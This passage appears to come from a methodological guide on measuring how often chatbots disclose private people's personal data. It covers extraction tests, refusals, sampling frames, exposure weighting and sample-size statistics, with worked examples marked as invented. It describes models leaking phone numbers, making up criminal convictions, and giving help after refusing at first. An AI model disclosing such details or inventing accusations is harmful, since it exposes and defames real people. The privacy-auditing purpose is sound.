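If the six wrong numbers are all different, that suggests the model was making them up. If they are all the same, that suggests the model had learned to link the number with Wenna's name or trade, or that it strongly tends to produce those digits. In that case, whoever owns the number might be getting her calls.

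The next step is to read the cited pages. In August 2026 a doctor in Germany learned that Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to search queries, was attributing another former professor's criminal conviction to the doctor. Fabbretti (2026) reports in *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito* that the articles AI Mode cited didn't mention the doctor's name. A tester who only checked that the answer had citations would have classed it as well supported.

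A chatbot can also accurately repeat a false statement from a web page. Rueda recounts that Petrini told reporters Google's AI summaries had shown fake customer-service numbers that scammers had put online. The tester therefore has to check whether the page contains the statement, whether the statement refers to the right person and whether it is true.

| Pattern over many runs | Most likely source | Remaining doubt |
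|---|---|---|
| Real number with search off | The weights | The model may have guessed it from a cue |
| Real number only with search on, and a cited page contains it | The web | The weights may contain it too |
| Real number only with search on, but no cited page contains it | Unclear | The chatbot may have read a page it didn't cite |
| Changing wrong numbers with search off | Invention | Some may belong to real people |
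| A fact from a cited page about someone else | A mix-up between two people | The page itself may be wrong |

The Spanish engineer's case could be tested by asking Gemini Flash for the same businesses' contact details with search off. If the engineer's number still appeared, the chatbot wouldn't need a live web page to produce it. The remaining explanations would be Petrini's idea of an old listing in the training data and Hernández-Orallo's idea of uneven digits. Only someone able to search the training data could decide between them, and even a complete search might miss a listing that had a different format or was in a scanned document.

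Even with web search on, some chatbots don't use it for every answer, so the tester needs a record of which answers did. Turning search off may also change how often the chatbot refuses, as in the example, and outsiders can't always tell whether the underlying model stays the same.

### What a chatbot can reveal and what it tends to reveal

Extraction tests on models with known training data mostly measure capability, meaning whether any prompt in the test can make the model produce a detail. Propensity is how often the model produces it in a given kind of use. For a detail s, the two can be written as:

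capability(s) = max over prompts p of P(s | p)

propensity(s) = Σ D(p) × P(s | p), summed over prompts p

P(s | p) is the probability that the output for prompt p contains s, and D(p) is the share of real use that p accounts for. Nobody can try every prompt, so a test gives only a lower bound on capability.

Suppose a model completes the choir's exact sentence with Wenna's number 60% of the time, and gives the number 1% of the time when someone asks for it using her name. Of 1,000 conversations that mention her, one contains the choir's sentence, 99 ask for her number, and the other 900 are about something else and never reveal it. The expected number of disclosures is 1 × 0.6 + 99 × 0.01, or about 1.6, so the propensity is about 0.16%, while the capability is at least 60%.

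The 60% figure is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the weights contain Wenna's number. The 0.16% figure is useful for estimating how many disclosures will happen in ordinary use, although a million such conversations would still produce about 1,600. A stranger determined to find her would ask only for her number and could ask repeatedly, so neither figure measures that risk. The chance of getting the number is 1% for one question, but the chance of getting it at least once in 100 separate conversations is about 63%.

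Propensity is therefore meaningless without a description of how the chatbot is used. It is also hard for outsiders to measure, because only the company running a chatbot can see what people ask it. A tester can write realistic questions, but has to guess how common each kind is. News reports don't give the rate either. At least eight people contacted the Spanish engineer, but nobody has published how many people asked Gemini Flash for a business's number over the same months, or how many received the engineer's number and didn't call.

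Extraction tests can't substitute for measuring propensity directly, because they can overstate it when they supply the original text and understate it when they use greedy decoding, which misses numbers that a chatbot would disclose only occasionally.

### What a refusal shows

Four of the five chatbots in Novak's trial refused to give the phone number. The refusals don't show whether those four could have provided it, because a model can recognize and refuse a request for contact details from its wording alone.

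The wording of a refusal also reveals little about what a model's weights contain. In EPIC's *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, a researcher at the US privacy organization asked Gemini for someone's home address without naming anyone. Gemini answered that it "cannot provide or search for" private individuals' addresses. This may accurately describe what the system would do, but it is no evidence of what the weights contain, since the request didn't identify a person.

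A test should therefore count refusals separately from answers in which the chatbot reports finding nothing. Suppose 200 volunteers have supplied their real numbers, and a chatbot gives 10 of them correctly, reports finding no number for 40 people and refuses for the other 150. It disclosed 5% of the numbers. If it had answered every request, the share could have been anywhere from 5% to 80%. The rate was 20% among the 50 people for whom it didn't refuse, but this is a fair estimate for everyone only if refusals are unrelated to whether the chatbot has the number.

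Chen and colleagues' experiment suggested that a model may have to recognize someone before it can apply a rule about them. In a model that works this way, a refusal is weak evidence that it has information about the person. Invented names are a useful control, because if the chatbot refuses just as often for invented people as for real ones, its refusals don't show which people it has information about.

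Developers can get a better answer by comparing the probability that the model assigns to each volunteer's real number with the probabilities it assigns to other numbers in the same format. WikiMem makes a similar comparison for occupations and birthplaces. The chatbot doesn't have to reply, so a refusal can't hide the result.

A chatbot may also refuse at first and then help later in the conversation. The EPIC researcher needed only two questions to get Gemini to explain how someone might physically locate a person. A test that marked the first answer as a refusal and stopped there would have counted the safeguard as successful. It is better to score the whole conversation, with a judge deciding whether the asker obtained the protected information or substantial help in finding it.

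### Testing a chatbot against its published rules

To call an answer a failure, a tester needs a rule about what the chatbot should have done. OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, barred models from providing private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available somewhere online. Whether information counted as private depended partly on context. For example, a model could give a public official's office phone number but should not give the official's personal number.

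Under a rule like this, disclosing personal information, such as a home address, can be a violation even if the chatbot found it on a public web page. Wenna's mobile number is harder to judge because she uses it both as her personal number and for customers. One grader might accept a chatbot giving it to someone who wanted a piano tuned, while another might call that a violation.

OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models followed each part of the Model Spec. For privacy, such a test needs requests that the chatbot should decline and similar ones that it should answer. The results then give two error rates:

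wrongful disclosure = forbidden requests that the chatbot fulfils / all forbidden requests

wrongful refusal = permitted requests that the chatbot refuses / all permitted requests

A chatbot that refused every request would bring the first rate to zero and the second to 100%. Its privacy score would be perfect, but nobody could use it to find a person who advertises a service.

Difficult prompts are good for finding weaknesses and for comparing versions of a model. They are of little use for estimating how often a rule fails in ordinary use, because most people don't ask difficult borderline questions.

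The rules can't prevent a disclosure that the model doesn't identify as harmful. The people who reached the Spanish engineer had asked for businesses' contact details, which almost any privacy rule would permit. Rueda quotes Petrini on similar cases in which Meta's WhatsApp assistant gave out a private person's number instead of a company's. Checking each number against the business's own website might have prevented these disclosures, but better refusals wouldn't have, since there was no apparent reason to refuse.

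### False accusations mixed with true details

In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organization based in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT had falsely answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The same answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

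noyb argued that the answer broke the requirement in European data protection law that personal data be accurate, and that a general warning about possible mistakes didn't excuse it. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, and to consider a fine.

By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when someone asked about a person, and it no longer repeated the accusation. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. Testing with search on can't settle this, because the retrieved pages may override what the model would otherwise have generated. The tester would have to ask again with search off, many times and on the same version of the model.

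Search can also cause false accusations, as in the German doctor's case. Google declined to act on the doctor's complaint, and on 24 September 2026 a court in Aachen provisionally barred it from repeating the statements. The court decided without hearing Google first, and Google can still challenge the order. Fabbretti writes that the court treated the answers as Google's own statements. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, a lawyer's account (Pfitzer, 2026), describes the legal ground as *Störerhaftung*, the liability of someone who contributes to an infringement without necessarily committing it.

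The doctor's colleague had found the accusation by searching for the doctor's name together with the German word for suspension from work. A search for the name alone might have missed it, but the added word could also have prompted the accusation, since a model might write about a suspension for any name paired with that word. A tester could check this by sending the same word with the names of other doctors. If the system wrote similar stories about all of them, the word would be the likely cause, but if it did so for only one, the problem would lie in how it connected that doctor with the pages it found.

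Many privacy tests would miss false accusations. A test that asks for someone's occupation, birthplace and phone number gives the model little chance to invent a conviction. The Norwegian man, by contrast, asked an open question. Even if an accusation appears, it doesn't change a score based on correct facts, as these invented answers about Wenna show.

| Answer | Correct facts | False statements | Precision |
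|---|---|---|---|
| Her trade and town | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Her trade and town, and a false conviction for theft | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| The same, with five more correct details | 7 | 1 | 88% |

The first two answers score the same on number of correct facts, although only one calls Wenna a thief. Their precision differs, but the third answer has higher precision than the second. The third is worse for Wenna because its extra details show which Wenna Tarbrook it is about and make the accusation more believable. A false conviction and a wrong eye colour also lower precision equally. A test therefore needs a separate count of serious false statements, with definitions fixed in advance and volunteers who can confirm that the statements are untrue.

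Even that count would miss the engineer's case if the test started from people's names, because nobody had asked the chatbots about the engineer. To find such cases, testers could ask volunteers for their phone numbers, have chatbots answer thousands of ordinary questions about businesses, and search the answers for those numbers. A match would show that a chatbot had given out a volunteer's number, which a test of its knowledge of businesses would record only as a wrong answer.

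## Choosing whom to test

A disclosure rate applies only to the population the tester sampled. A chatbot that gives out the phone numbers of 5% of journalists might give out those of 30% of piano tuners, who advertise their numbers, and of hardly any schoolteachers.

Researchers don't always test the people they are concerned about. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* starts with a user who finds that a model has memorized their birthday or home address and asks it not to disclose them. But its leakage test covers only public figures. The test can show that such leaks happen, but not how many ordinary users would have reason to make that request.

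The list or source from which a tester draws subjects is called a sampling frame. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely used benchmarks for tasks such as recommending products and finding passages of text. Seven of them excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the items they could have covered. None of the ten concerned privacy, but the arithmetic is the same:

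rate(population) = (1 − W) × rate(covered) + W × rate(left out)

W is the share of the population that the frame leaves out. Suppose a frame covers 10% of a town's residents, and a model discloses a fact about 20% of the residents in the frame. The rate for the whole town could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

Li also points out that when a fixed rule excludes a group entirely, no weighting of the remaining items can make up for it. For example, giving more weight to the most obscure people on Wikidata would still leave out people like Wenna, who has no entry.

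### Whom each frame leaves out

| Sampling frame | Whom it leaves out | Where the correct answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Anyone without an entry, which means nearly all ordinary people | The entry |
| The Enron emails | Anyone outside one US company and its contacts around 2000 | The emails |
| People whom software detects in a training corpus | People who aren't in the corpus, and people whose names or details the software misses | The surrounding text |
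| An online volunteer panel | People who don't join panels or won't enter their name | The volunteers |
| A public register, with consent | People who aren't on the register, don't reply or decline | The volunteers, and sometimes the register |

Staufer lists studies of people outside Wikidata as future work. Makhlouf and colleagues describe the Enron emails as the only public collection that is both rich in real personal details and known to be in models' training data, but acknowledge that "other data are untested".

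Detecting people in a training corpus seems to get closer to the general population, but the selection rules can exclude most of them. Luo and colleagues started with passages containing both an email address and a phone number, and generally kept those in which software found exactly one person's name. The choir's page gives Wenna's phone number without an email address, so she would not have been in their sample. They would usually have excluded a club's list of committee members too, because it has several names. *Leak It* (2026) selected its test items with a filter that recognizes the format of personal details, without searching for anyone by name. This protects individuals, but it produces a sample of text strings, some of which may belong to companies.

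In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong and colleagues show how checking facts can also narrow a sampling frame. To find résumés, they searched the text inside images from a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images. They could download 3,634 of the images they found, and 805 of those were legible résumés or cover letters that didn't look fake. They then looked for a public profile or news article that matched each one on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. They found a match for 168, which suggests that the whole collection has between 136,000 and 200,000 such images.

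The last check removed 79% of the 805 documents. It guarded against counting invented people, but it also removed real people with no public profile, about whom the least has been published. Many of the people in the remaining 168 documents worked in information technology, engineering, graphic design or marketing. Testing them would mostly measure what models disclose about people with LinkedIn pages.

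The résumés in the dataset also contained other people's details, including referees' contact information and children's birth dates. A sampling frame of only résumé writers would omit these people.

Volunteer panels, such as the one Staufer and Morehouse used, reach people without an online profile, but only those willing to take part. A tester can instead draw names at random from a public register, such as a list of voters or licensed tradespeople, write to those people and test only the ones who agree. Unlike with an open call for volunteers, the tester then knows how many people didn't take part, and can often compare their ages and districts with those of the people who did.

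Registers have gaps as well. A list of voters leaves out children and most foreign residents. Its public version may also omit people who asked the authorities to withhold their details, such as those hiding from a violent former partner, who have more to lose from a disclosure than almost anyone else.

### Names that software misses

A frame built by software depends on how well the software recognizes names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One is Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. They put each name into two-sentence texts that could be about either a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models to find the personal details.

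GPT-5 found 72% of these unusual names, compared with 97% of 200 popular American first names. It found only 12% of names that resemble minerals. GPT-5-mini found 86% of the unusual names and nearly all the popular ones. The texts were ambiguous by design, so models probably miss fewer names on ordinary web pages. Pham and colleagues also showed people a selection of names that models often got wrong, and people recognized only 66% of them as human names.

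Software might mistake "Tarbrook" for the name of a village and leave Wenna out of a sampling frame, even if it had processed every article about her. How this affects the measured rate depends on whether models disclose more about people with unusual names. They might, because someone with a rare name has fewer namesakes to be confused with.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people in a corpus have common names and 200 have unusual ones, and software finds 97% of those with common names and 72% of those with unusual ones. The sampling frame then contains 776 people with common names and 144 with unusual ones. If a model discloses the phone numbers of 2% of people with common names and 10% of people with unusual ones, the true rate is 3.6%, but a tester sampling from the frame would measure about 3.3%.

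The tester can correct this error by dividing each person's weight by the chance that the software would find them. Each detected person with an unusual name would count as 1/0.72, or about 1.4 people. To estimate that chance, someone has to read a random sample of pages and note which names the software missed. The correction fails for names that the software never finds.

Name-detection software also flags names that don't belong to real people. Hong and colleagues used a Microsoft tool that flagged names in about 1.3 million of 12.8 million captions. Many of the detections were wrong, and the researchers had to remove clothing brands and cartoon characters by hand. If such entries stay in a sampling frame, they lower the measured rate because they add subjects with no personal details to disclose.

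### Counting exposures

Once a tester has a frame, they sort the people in it into strata, groups with similar exposure counts that the tester measures separately. When the training data are public, software can do the counting. *Infini-gram* (2024) builds a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Wenna Tarbrook" are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. On RedPajama, a trillion-token corpus, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The program can also retrieve the documents containing the name for the tester to read.

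*Counting Clues* (2025), which used the tool to count mentions of medical diagnoses, describes some practical limits. The tool matches tokens, so a capital letter or a space before a word can change the count. The researchers therefore combined four versions of each term, the most the tool accepts in one group of alternatives. The tool can count two terms as occurring together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. A search for Wenna's name near her phone number would miss a long article with her name at the top and the number at the end. It would also miss a page where she appears as "Mrs Tarbrook".

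Namesakes cause larger errors. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 random names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list subjects that share a name, and found an average of 4.6 subjects per name. This count leaves out namesakes without a Wikipedia page.

*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) describes two errors in records of scientific authors, merging several people into one and splitting one person's records among several. In one case, merging made an author named Wang appear to publish 11 papers a day. According to the paper, these errors particularly affect scholars from language backgrounds where many people share a name. In a privacy test, merging would put many of those scholars in too high an exposure stratum. The model would then seem to disclose little about people with high exposure counts, when these people actually appeared rarely in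 its training data.

To correct a count for namesakes, the tester can read a random sample of the passages. Suppose a subject's name occurs 2,000 times in the corpus, and 3 of 100 sampled passages are about the subject. The best estimate is 60 mentions, but with so small a sample the true number could be between about 12 and 170. Searching for the name together with the subject's town would remove most namesakes, but also any passage that doesn't mention the town. For phone numbers, it is simpler to count the phone number itself. The tester still has to check some passages, because the number may have had a previous owner.

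It is better to keep people with common names and report them as a separate group than to exclude them.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* also shows that models can write biographies that mix several people with the same name, so each statement is true of one of them but the whole is false. A tester who checked each statement separately could mark them all correct, so namesakes can distort the scoring as well as the counts.

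Testers can't count how often a person appears in a commercial model's secret training data, so they need a substitute. Wikipedia page views don't work for ordinary people, who have no page. Pham and colleagues used the number of Google results for each name, which is available for everyone but includes namesakes and changes over time. Counts from an open web corpus are probably the best substitute, because commercial developers also train on large amounts of web text, and testers can inspect the passages counted.

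A poor substitute for the real counts hides differences between strata. Suppose a model discloses the phone numbers of 20% of people in a high-exposure group and of nobody in a low-exposure group of the same size. If the substitute sorts people at random, both groups will show a rate of about 10%, and exposure will seem not to matter. Testers can check a substitute against the real counts on an open model before using it on a commercial one.

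### One set of results, three rates

The recovery rates that Makhlouf and colleagues found for Enron email addresses show how much the mix of strata can change an overall result. To get an overall rate from such results, a tester multiplies each stratum's rate rₛ by its share of the population wₛ and adds up the products:

R = Σ wₛ × rₛ

The last three columns of the table give different sets of weights for the same results.

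| Occurrences in training data | Addresses recovered | Rate | Equal weights | Enron's own mix | Illustrative mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 | 0.17% | 16.7% | 2.1% | 80% |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 | 0.33% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 15% |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 | 0.31% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 5% |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 | 0.67% | 16.7% | 32.5% | 0% |
| 14–49 | 335 of 13,232 | 2.53% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 0% |
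| 50 or more | 1,191 of 4,422 | 26.93% | 16.7% | 5.1% | 0% |
| **Overall rate** | | | **5.2%** | **2.1%** | **0.2%** |

With equal weights, the overall rate is the plain average of the six rates:

(0.17 + 0.33 + 0.31 + 0.67 + 2.53 + 26.93) / 6 = 30.94 / 6 = 5.2%

With Enron's own mix, each rate counts in proportion to the number of addresses in its group:

0.021 × 0.17 + 0.267 × 0.33 + 0.183 × 0.31 + 0.325 × 0.67 + 0.153 × 2.53 + 0.051 × 26.93 = 2.1%

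This equals the total number of recovered addresses divided by the total number of addresses, or 1,843 / 86,689.

The last column is an illustration of a population whose addresses have rarely appeared online. It assumes that 80% of the addresses occur once, 15% two or three times and 5% four or five times:

0.80 × 0.17 + 0.15 × 0.33 + 0.05 × 0.31 = 0.2%

All three calculations use the same models and outputs, but the highest rate is about 26 times the lowest. Equal weights don't match any real population, and addresses that occur at least 50 times account for 87% of the 5.2% rate. A tester might still choose equal numbers of subjects from each stratum, to have enough people in the small ones, but should then weight the results to match the population.

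The 0.2% applies to an invented population and is not an estimate for the general public. Nobody has measured how often ordinary people's addresses occur in training data, and the 80%, 15% and 5% are made up. The calculation also assumes that an address on a choir's website would leak as readily as one in an office email that occurs equally often. Even for the invented population, the result is imprecise because it depends mostly on three addresses recovered in one stratum. Allowing for chance in that stratum alone gives a range of about 0.1% to 0.5%.

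### People, records and sources

The weights also depend on whether the tester counts people or occurrences. Suppose 90 people have an email address that occurs once in the training data, and 10 people have one that occurs 50 times. At the Enron rates, a model would disclose the addresses of about 2.8% of these people. But if the tester picks occurrences at random, the rate rises to about 23%, because 500 of the 590 occurrences are of the 10 repeated addresses. The first figure is the right one for estimating how many people a model exposes.

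Researchers use other units too. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives the share of the model's outputs that match its training data. That share is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how many people the matching text concerns. Makhlouf and colleagues count distinct addresses and phone numbers, so someone with three addresses counts three times, while an office phone number that ten people share counts once.

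Averaging over facts can also hide how many people a model has information about. Llama 3.1 8B's average score for Staufer's lesser-known group was only 22.4%, but just 3 of the 100 people had no memorized facts. Some facts, such as a person's sex, were easy to guess, so the model hadn't necessarily learned about the other 97.

People from the same source also tend to have similar results. If a tester takes 200 subjects from one staff directory, a model may disclose many of their numbers because it has learned the directory's format, or none because it never trained on the directory. Either result would mostly reflect the model's exposure to that directory. Drawing one or two people from each of many websites would give a better picture of a wider population.

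Similar names can link people too. Borkar and colleagues examined email addresses that became extractable only after further training. These addresses shared more character sequences with the later training text than did addresses that had the same first name but did not become extractable. Two people called John may therefore not be independent subjects, even if their details come from different websites.

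### People absent from the training data

The tester should draw the control group for guessing from the same sampling frame as the other subjects and select it by the same rules. If the subjects were tradespeople from a business register and the controls were recent school leavers, the groups would differ in age and typical first names, and one group might be easier to guess about.

An exposure count of zero can be wrong, because the search might miss a misspelled name. A zero count in an open corpus is weaker evidence about a commercial model, because the developer may have trained it on other pages.

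### When collecting the answers is an intrusion

To check what a model states about private people, a tester needs correct facts about them, but gathering those facts can harm the privacy the test is meant to protect. Wenna's trade, town, phone number and gardening posts are on separate pages, and few people would ever connect them. Legal scholars call the protection this gives her "practical obscurity". A spreadsheet that puts these details in one row removes that protection, even if every entry was already public.

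Hong and colleagues faced this problem when they looked up the people in the résumés. Their university's ethics board didn't consider the work human subjects research, because the dataset came from the web. The researchers took precautions anyway, because they thought the board's decision didn't settle whether the study was ethical. They kept the images on a secure server, rewrote the text of their examples, and added false details so that nobody could recognize the people in them. They also note that European data protection law has no general exemption for publicly accessible information. It does allow some flexibility for research, with strict safeguards.

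*Leak It* masked every identifier at the moment of measurement, so that none appeared in its logs or published files. The paper acknowledges that this procedure is both an audit and an attack. Masking works well when a program can compare the output with the training data, but less well when a person has to decide whether a model's description of someone's job is close enough to the truth.

Invented biographies, like those Wei and colleagues inserted into training data, avoid most of these problems but can't show what models disclose about real people. Testing real people who consent is the obvious alternative, but the sample is less representative because people who are careful about their privacy are more likely to refuse. It is better to report how many people declined and accept that the result may not apply to them. A tester can't fix the sample by secretly researching them.

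Participants should also consent to where their details are sent, since a company that runs a commercial chatbot receives every prompt. Running an open model on the tester's own computer avoids sending the details to a company. Hashing phone numbers, which means storing a scrambled version of each one, does not protect them enough on its own, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match.

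### A sampling design

Suppose a tester wants to know how often an open model discloses the phone numbers of ordinary adults in one county. The following design uses a public register, with consent.

1. **Define the population before drawing names.** It might be all adults in the county except public figures, with a written rule for who counts as one.
2. **Draw names at random from the register.** People with common or unusual names stay in the sample, and no software decides whether a name looks human.
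3. **Write to the people drawn and ask for consent.** Those who agree enter their own phone number. The tester records how many refuse or don't reply, and compares their ages and districts with those of the volunteers.
4. **Count each number in the model's training data.** The tester reads some of the passages to check that the number belonged to the volunteer at the time, and notes which websites it came from.
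5. **Sort the volunteers by exposure count and choose whom to test.** The tester takes everyone from the small high-exposure strata and a random selection from the large low-exposure ones.
6. **Run the model locally and count people, not numbers.** Someone with two phones counts once, and the tester notes which volunteers share a household or a website.
7. **Weight the results to match the volunteers, then the county.** The tester publishes the rate for each stratum alongside the overall rate, and deletes the phone numbers when the checks are finished.

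The invented results below show the weighting when a tester selects 500 of 2,000 volunteers. Each person's weight is the number of volunteers in their stratum divided by the number tested in that stratum.

| Occurrences of the phone number | Volunteers | Tested | Weight | Numbers disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 200 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1–5 | 400 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| 6–49 | 80 | 80 | 1 | 2 |
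| 50 or more | 20 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 2,000 | 500 | | 8 |

The model disclosed 8 of the 500 numbers, or 1.6%. But people with much-copied numbers are overrepresented among the 500, so the rate for all the volunteers is lower:

(0 × 7.5 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 1) / 2,000 = 9 / 2,000 = 0.45%

The 200 people whose numbers never occur in the training data are the control for guessing. The model gave none of their numbers, so there is no sign that the eight numbers it got right were lucky guesses.

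To apply the 0.45% to the whole county, the tester would give more weight to volunteers from age groups and districts where few people took part. This wouldn't correct for other differences, so the rate would still be too high if, for example, tradespeople who advertise their numbers were more willing to volunteer than neighbours of the same age who keep theirs private.

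## How many people to test, and which number to report

In the county example, testing a random 500 of the 2,000 volunteers would have produced about two disclosures instead of eight. When disclosures are this rare, a small test can easily find none, and a larger one may still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

### The chance of seeing a single case

Suppose a model discloses a detail about a share p of a population. The chance that it discloses nothing about one randomly chosen person is 1 − p, and the chance that it discloses nothing about any of n independently chosen people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one disclosure is therefore:

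P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the number of people to test:

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 Enron email addresses that occur once in the training data, which gives p = 0.00166 and n = 1,802.

| People tested | Chance of seeing at least one disclosure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15% |
| 303 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 81% |
| 1,802 | 95% |

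The number of people actually needed could be quite different. The rate is for addresses rather than people, and it pools seven models, so a test of one model would probably need more subjects. The rate's 95% interval runs from about 1 in 3,000, which would require about 9,000 people, to about 1 in 200, which would require about 600.

Estimating the rate also takes many more people than seeing one case. One disclosure among 1,802 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 71,000 to 1 in 320. A tester would need about 15 cases, and so about 9,000 people, to estimate a rate of 3 in 1,806 to within half its value.

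The tester should choose the sample size before starting. If the tester instead stops at the first disclosure and reports one divided by the number of people tested, the reported rate will on average be more than six times too high, because some tests stop very early by luck.

### When a test finds nothing

The same formula shows what a result of zero can rule out. The upper limit is the rate at which a test of n people would find nothing only 5% of the time:

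(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation becomes np ≈ −log(0.05) ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which medical researchers use when a trial finds no cases of a rare complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion of the problem.

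The first three rows of the table are results from Staufer and Morehouse's 303 volunteers, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Result | Upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 phone numbers, none correct | 53% | 75% |
| 9 medical conditions, none correct | 28% | 33% |
| 47 heights, none correct | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| 303 people, no disclosures | 0.98% | 0.99% |
| 2,995 people, no disclosures | 0.10% | 0.10% |

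If all 303 volunteers had tested their phone numbers and GPT-4o had got none right, the true rate could still have been about 1%. The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which calculates how many human-written documents an AI-text detector must check without a false alarm to show that its error rate is below 0.1%.

Common statistical software can hide this uncertainty. A bootstrap estimates the margin of error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. If every result is zero, every new sample is too, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that Student intervals, which use the spread of the results, fail in the same way. The exact formula above avoids the problem.

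Finding no disclosures in the sample from a large stratum can still leave the overall rate very uncertain. In the county example, the model was tested on 200 numbers that never occurred in the training data, and it disclosed none of them. But those 200 represented 1,500 of the 2,000 volunteers, and the model could still have guessed the numbers of about 20 of the 1,500. That would raise the overall rate from 0.45% to about 1.5%.

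### People who are not independent

Both calculations assume that one person's result gives no information about another's. Suppose a tester instead takes ten people from each of 180 staff directories, and the model discloses either all ten numbers from a directory or none. The 1,800 people provide only 180 independent chances, and at a disclosure rate of 3 in 1,806, the probability of seeing any disclosure falls from 95% to 26%. Similarly, if the tester saw no disclosures among 300 people from 30 directories, the upper limit would be about 10%, not 1%.

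Real groups are rarely so uniform. Survey statisticians use an approximation for the effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of people in each group, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With ten people per group and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. A sample of 303 people then counts as about 108, which raises the upper limit to 2.7%, and the number of people needed to see one case rises from 1,802 to about 5,000. If the test finds no disclosures, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results and has to take a value from another study or report the limit for several values.

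### Asking again

For one person and one prompt, the formula also gives the chance that a detail appears at least once in n queries. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) applied it to 10,000 Enron emails. They prompted models with the first 50 tokens of each email and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of the emails. With unlimited random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the share rose to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

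Greedy decoding can also overstate what someone would get from a few queries. With Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of appearing reached the greedy rate only after more than 17 random samples per email.

A stranger who queried a model many times would still have to pick the right answer out of the wrong ones, but Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check sensitive details, such as phone numbers, by other means. In those cases, a correct answer that appears only after many queries may be as damaging as one that appears on the first.

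But with no limit on queries, almost any text will eventually appear. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a text extractable only if it is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of queries and is more probable than comparable text from outside the training data. By the paper's measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 queries.

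Repeated queries also make a correct guess more likely. If a model always gets the first six digits of an office's phone numbers right and picks the last four at random, it has a 63% chance of producing a particular number within 10,000 tries. The control group for guessing therefore needs as many queries per person as the main group.

### Why more queries don't replace more people

Two models with the same disclosure rate per query can reveal different numbers of people's details. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times about each of 100 people, and 1% of the 10,000 answers contain the right phone number. If the model has a 1% chance of disclosing the person's number each time it is asked, about 63 people's numbers will appear at least once. If it always discloses one person's number and never anyone else's, only one person's number will appear.

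Real models fall in between. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, ran each prompt ten times and searched the models' full training data for matches. When the prompt was the start of a training document, between 9.0% and 13.6% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. If every output had the same independent chance of containing such a match, at least 61% of prompts would have produced one within ten tries. The actual share was between 21.1% and 35.9%, because some prompts produced matches repeatedly and many never did.

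All the answers come from the same weights, so if the weights don't contain Wenna's number, asking again can't make the model recall it. Ten thousand queries about ten people therefore provide evidence about only ten people. Barmina and colleagues account for repeated outputs in their margins of error by resampling whole prompts, each with all ten of its outputs. A privacy tester can likewise resample people, keeping all the queries about each person together.

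### Rates per prompt, per fact and per person

The more facts a tester checks about each person, the more likely the model is also to disclose at least one of them. If it has an independent 1% chance of disclosing each of 20 facts, it has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, chance of disclosing at least one. Without independence, the same 1% rate could affect as few as 1% of people, if the model discloses all 20 facts about the same few, or as many as 20%, if it never discloses more than one fact about anyone. The tester therefore has to count the people affected directly.

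The invented test below covers 1,000 people, with ten facts about each and 20 prompts for each fact.

| Unit | Tested | With a correct disclosure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200,000 | 400 | 0.2% |
| Facts | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| People | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A company could truthfully report 0.2% and a critic 5%. The rate per person is the most relevant to how many people a model exposes, but it means little without the number of facts and prompts used, because using more of either can only raise the rate.

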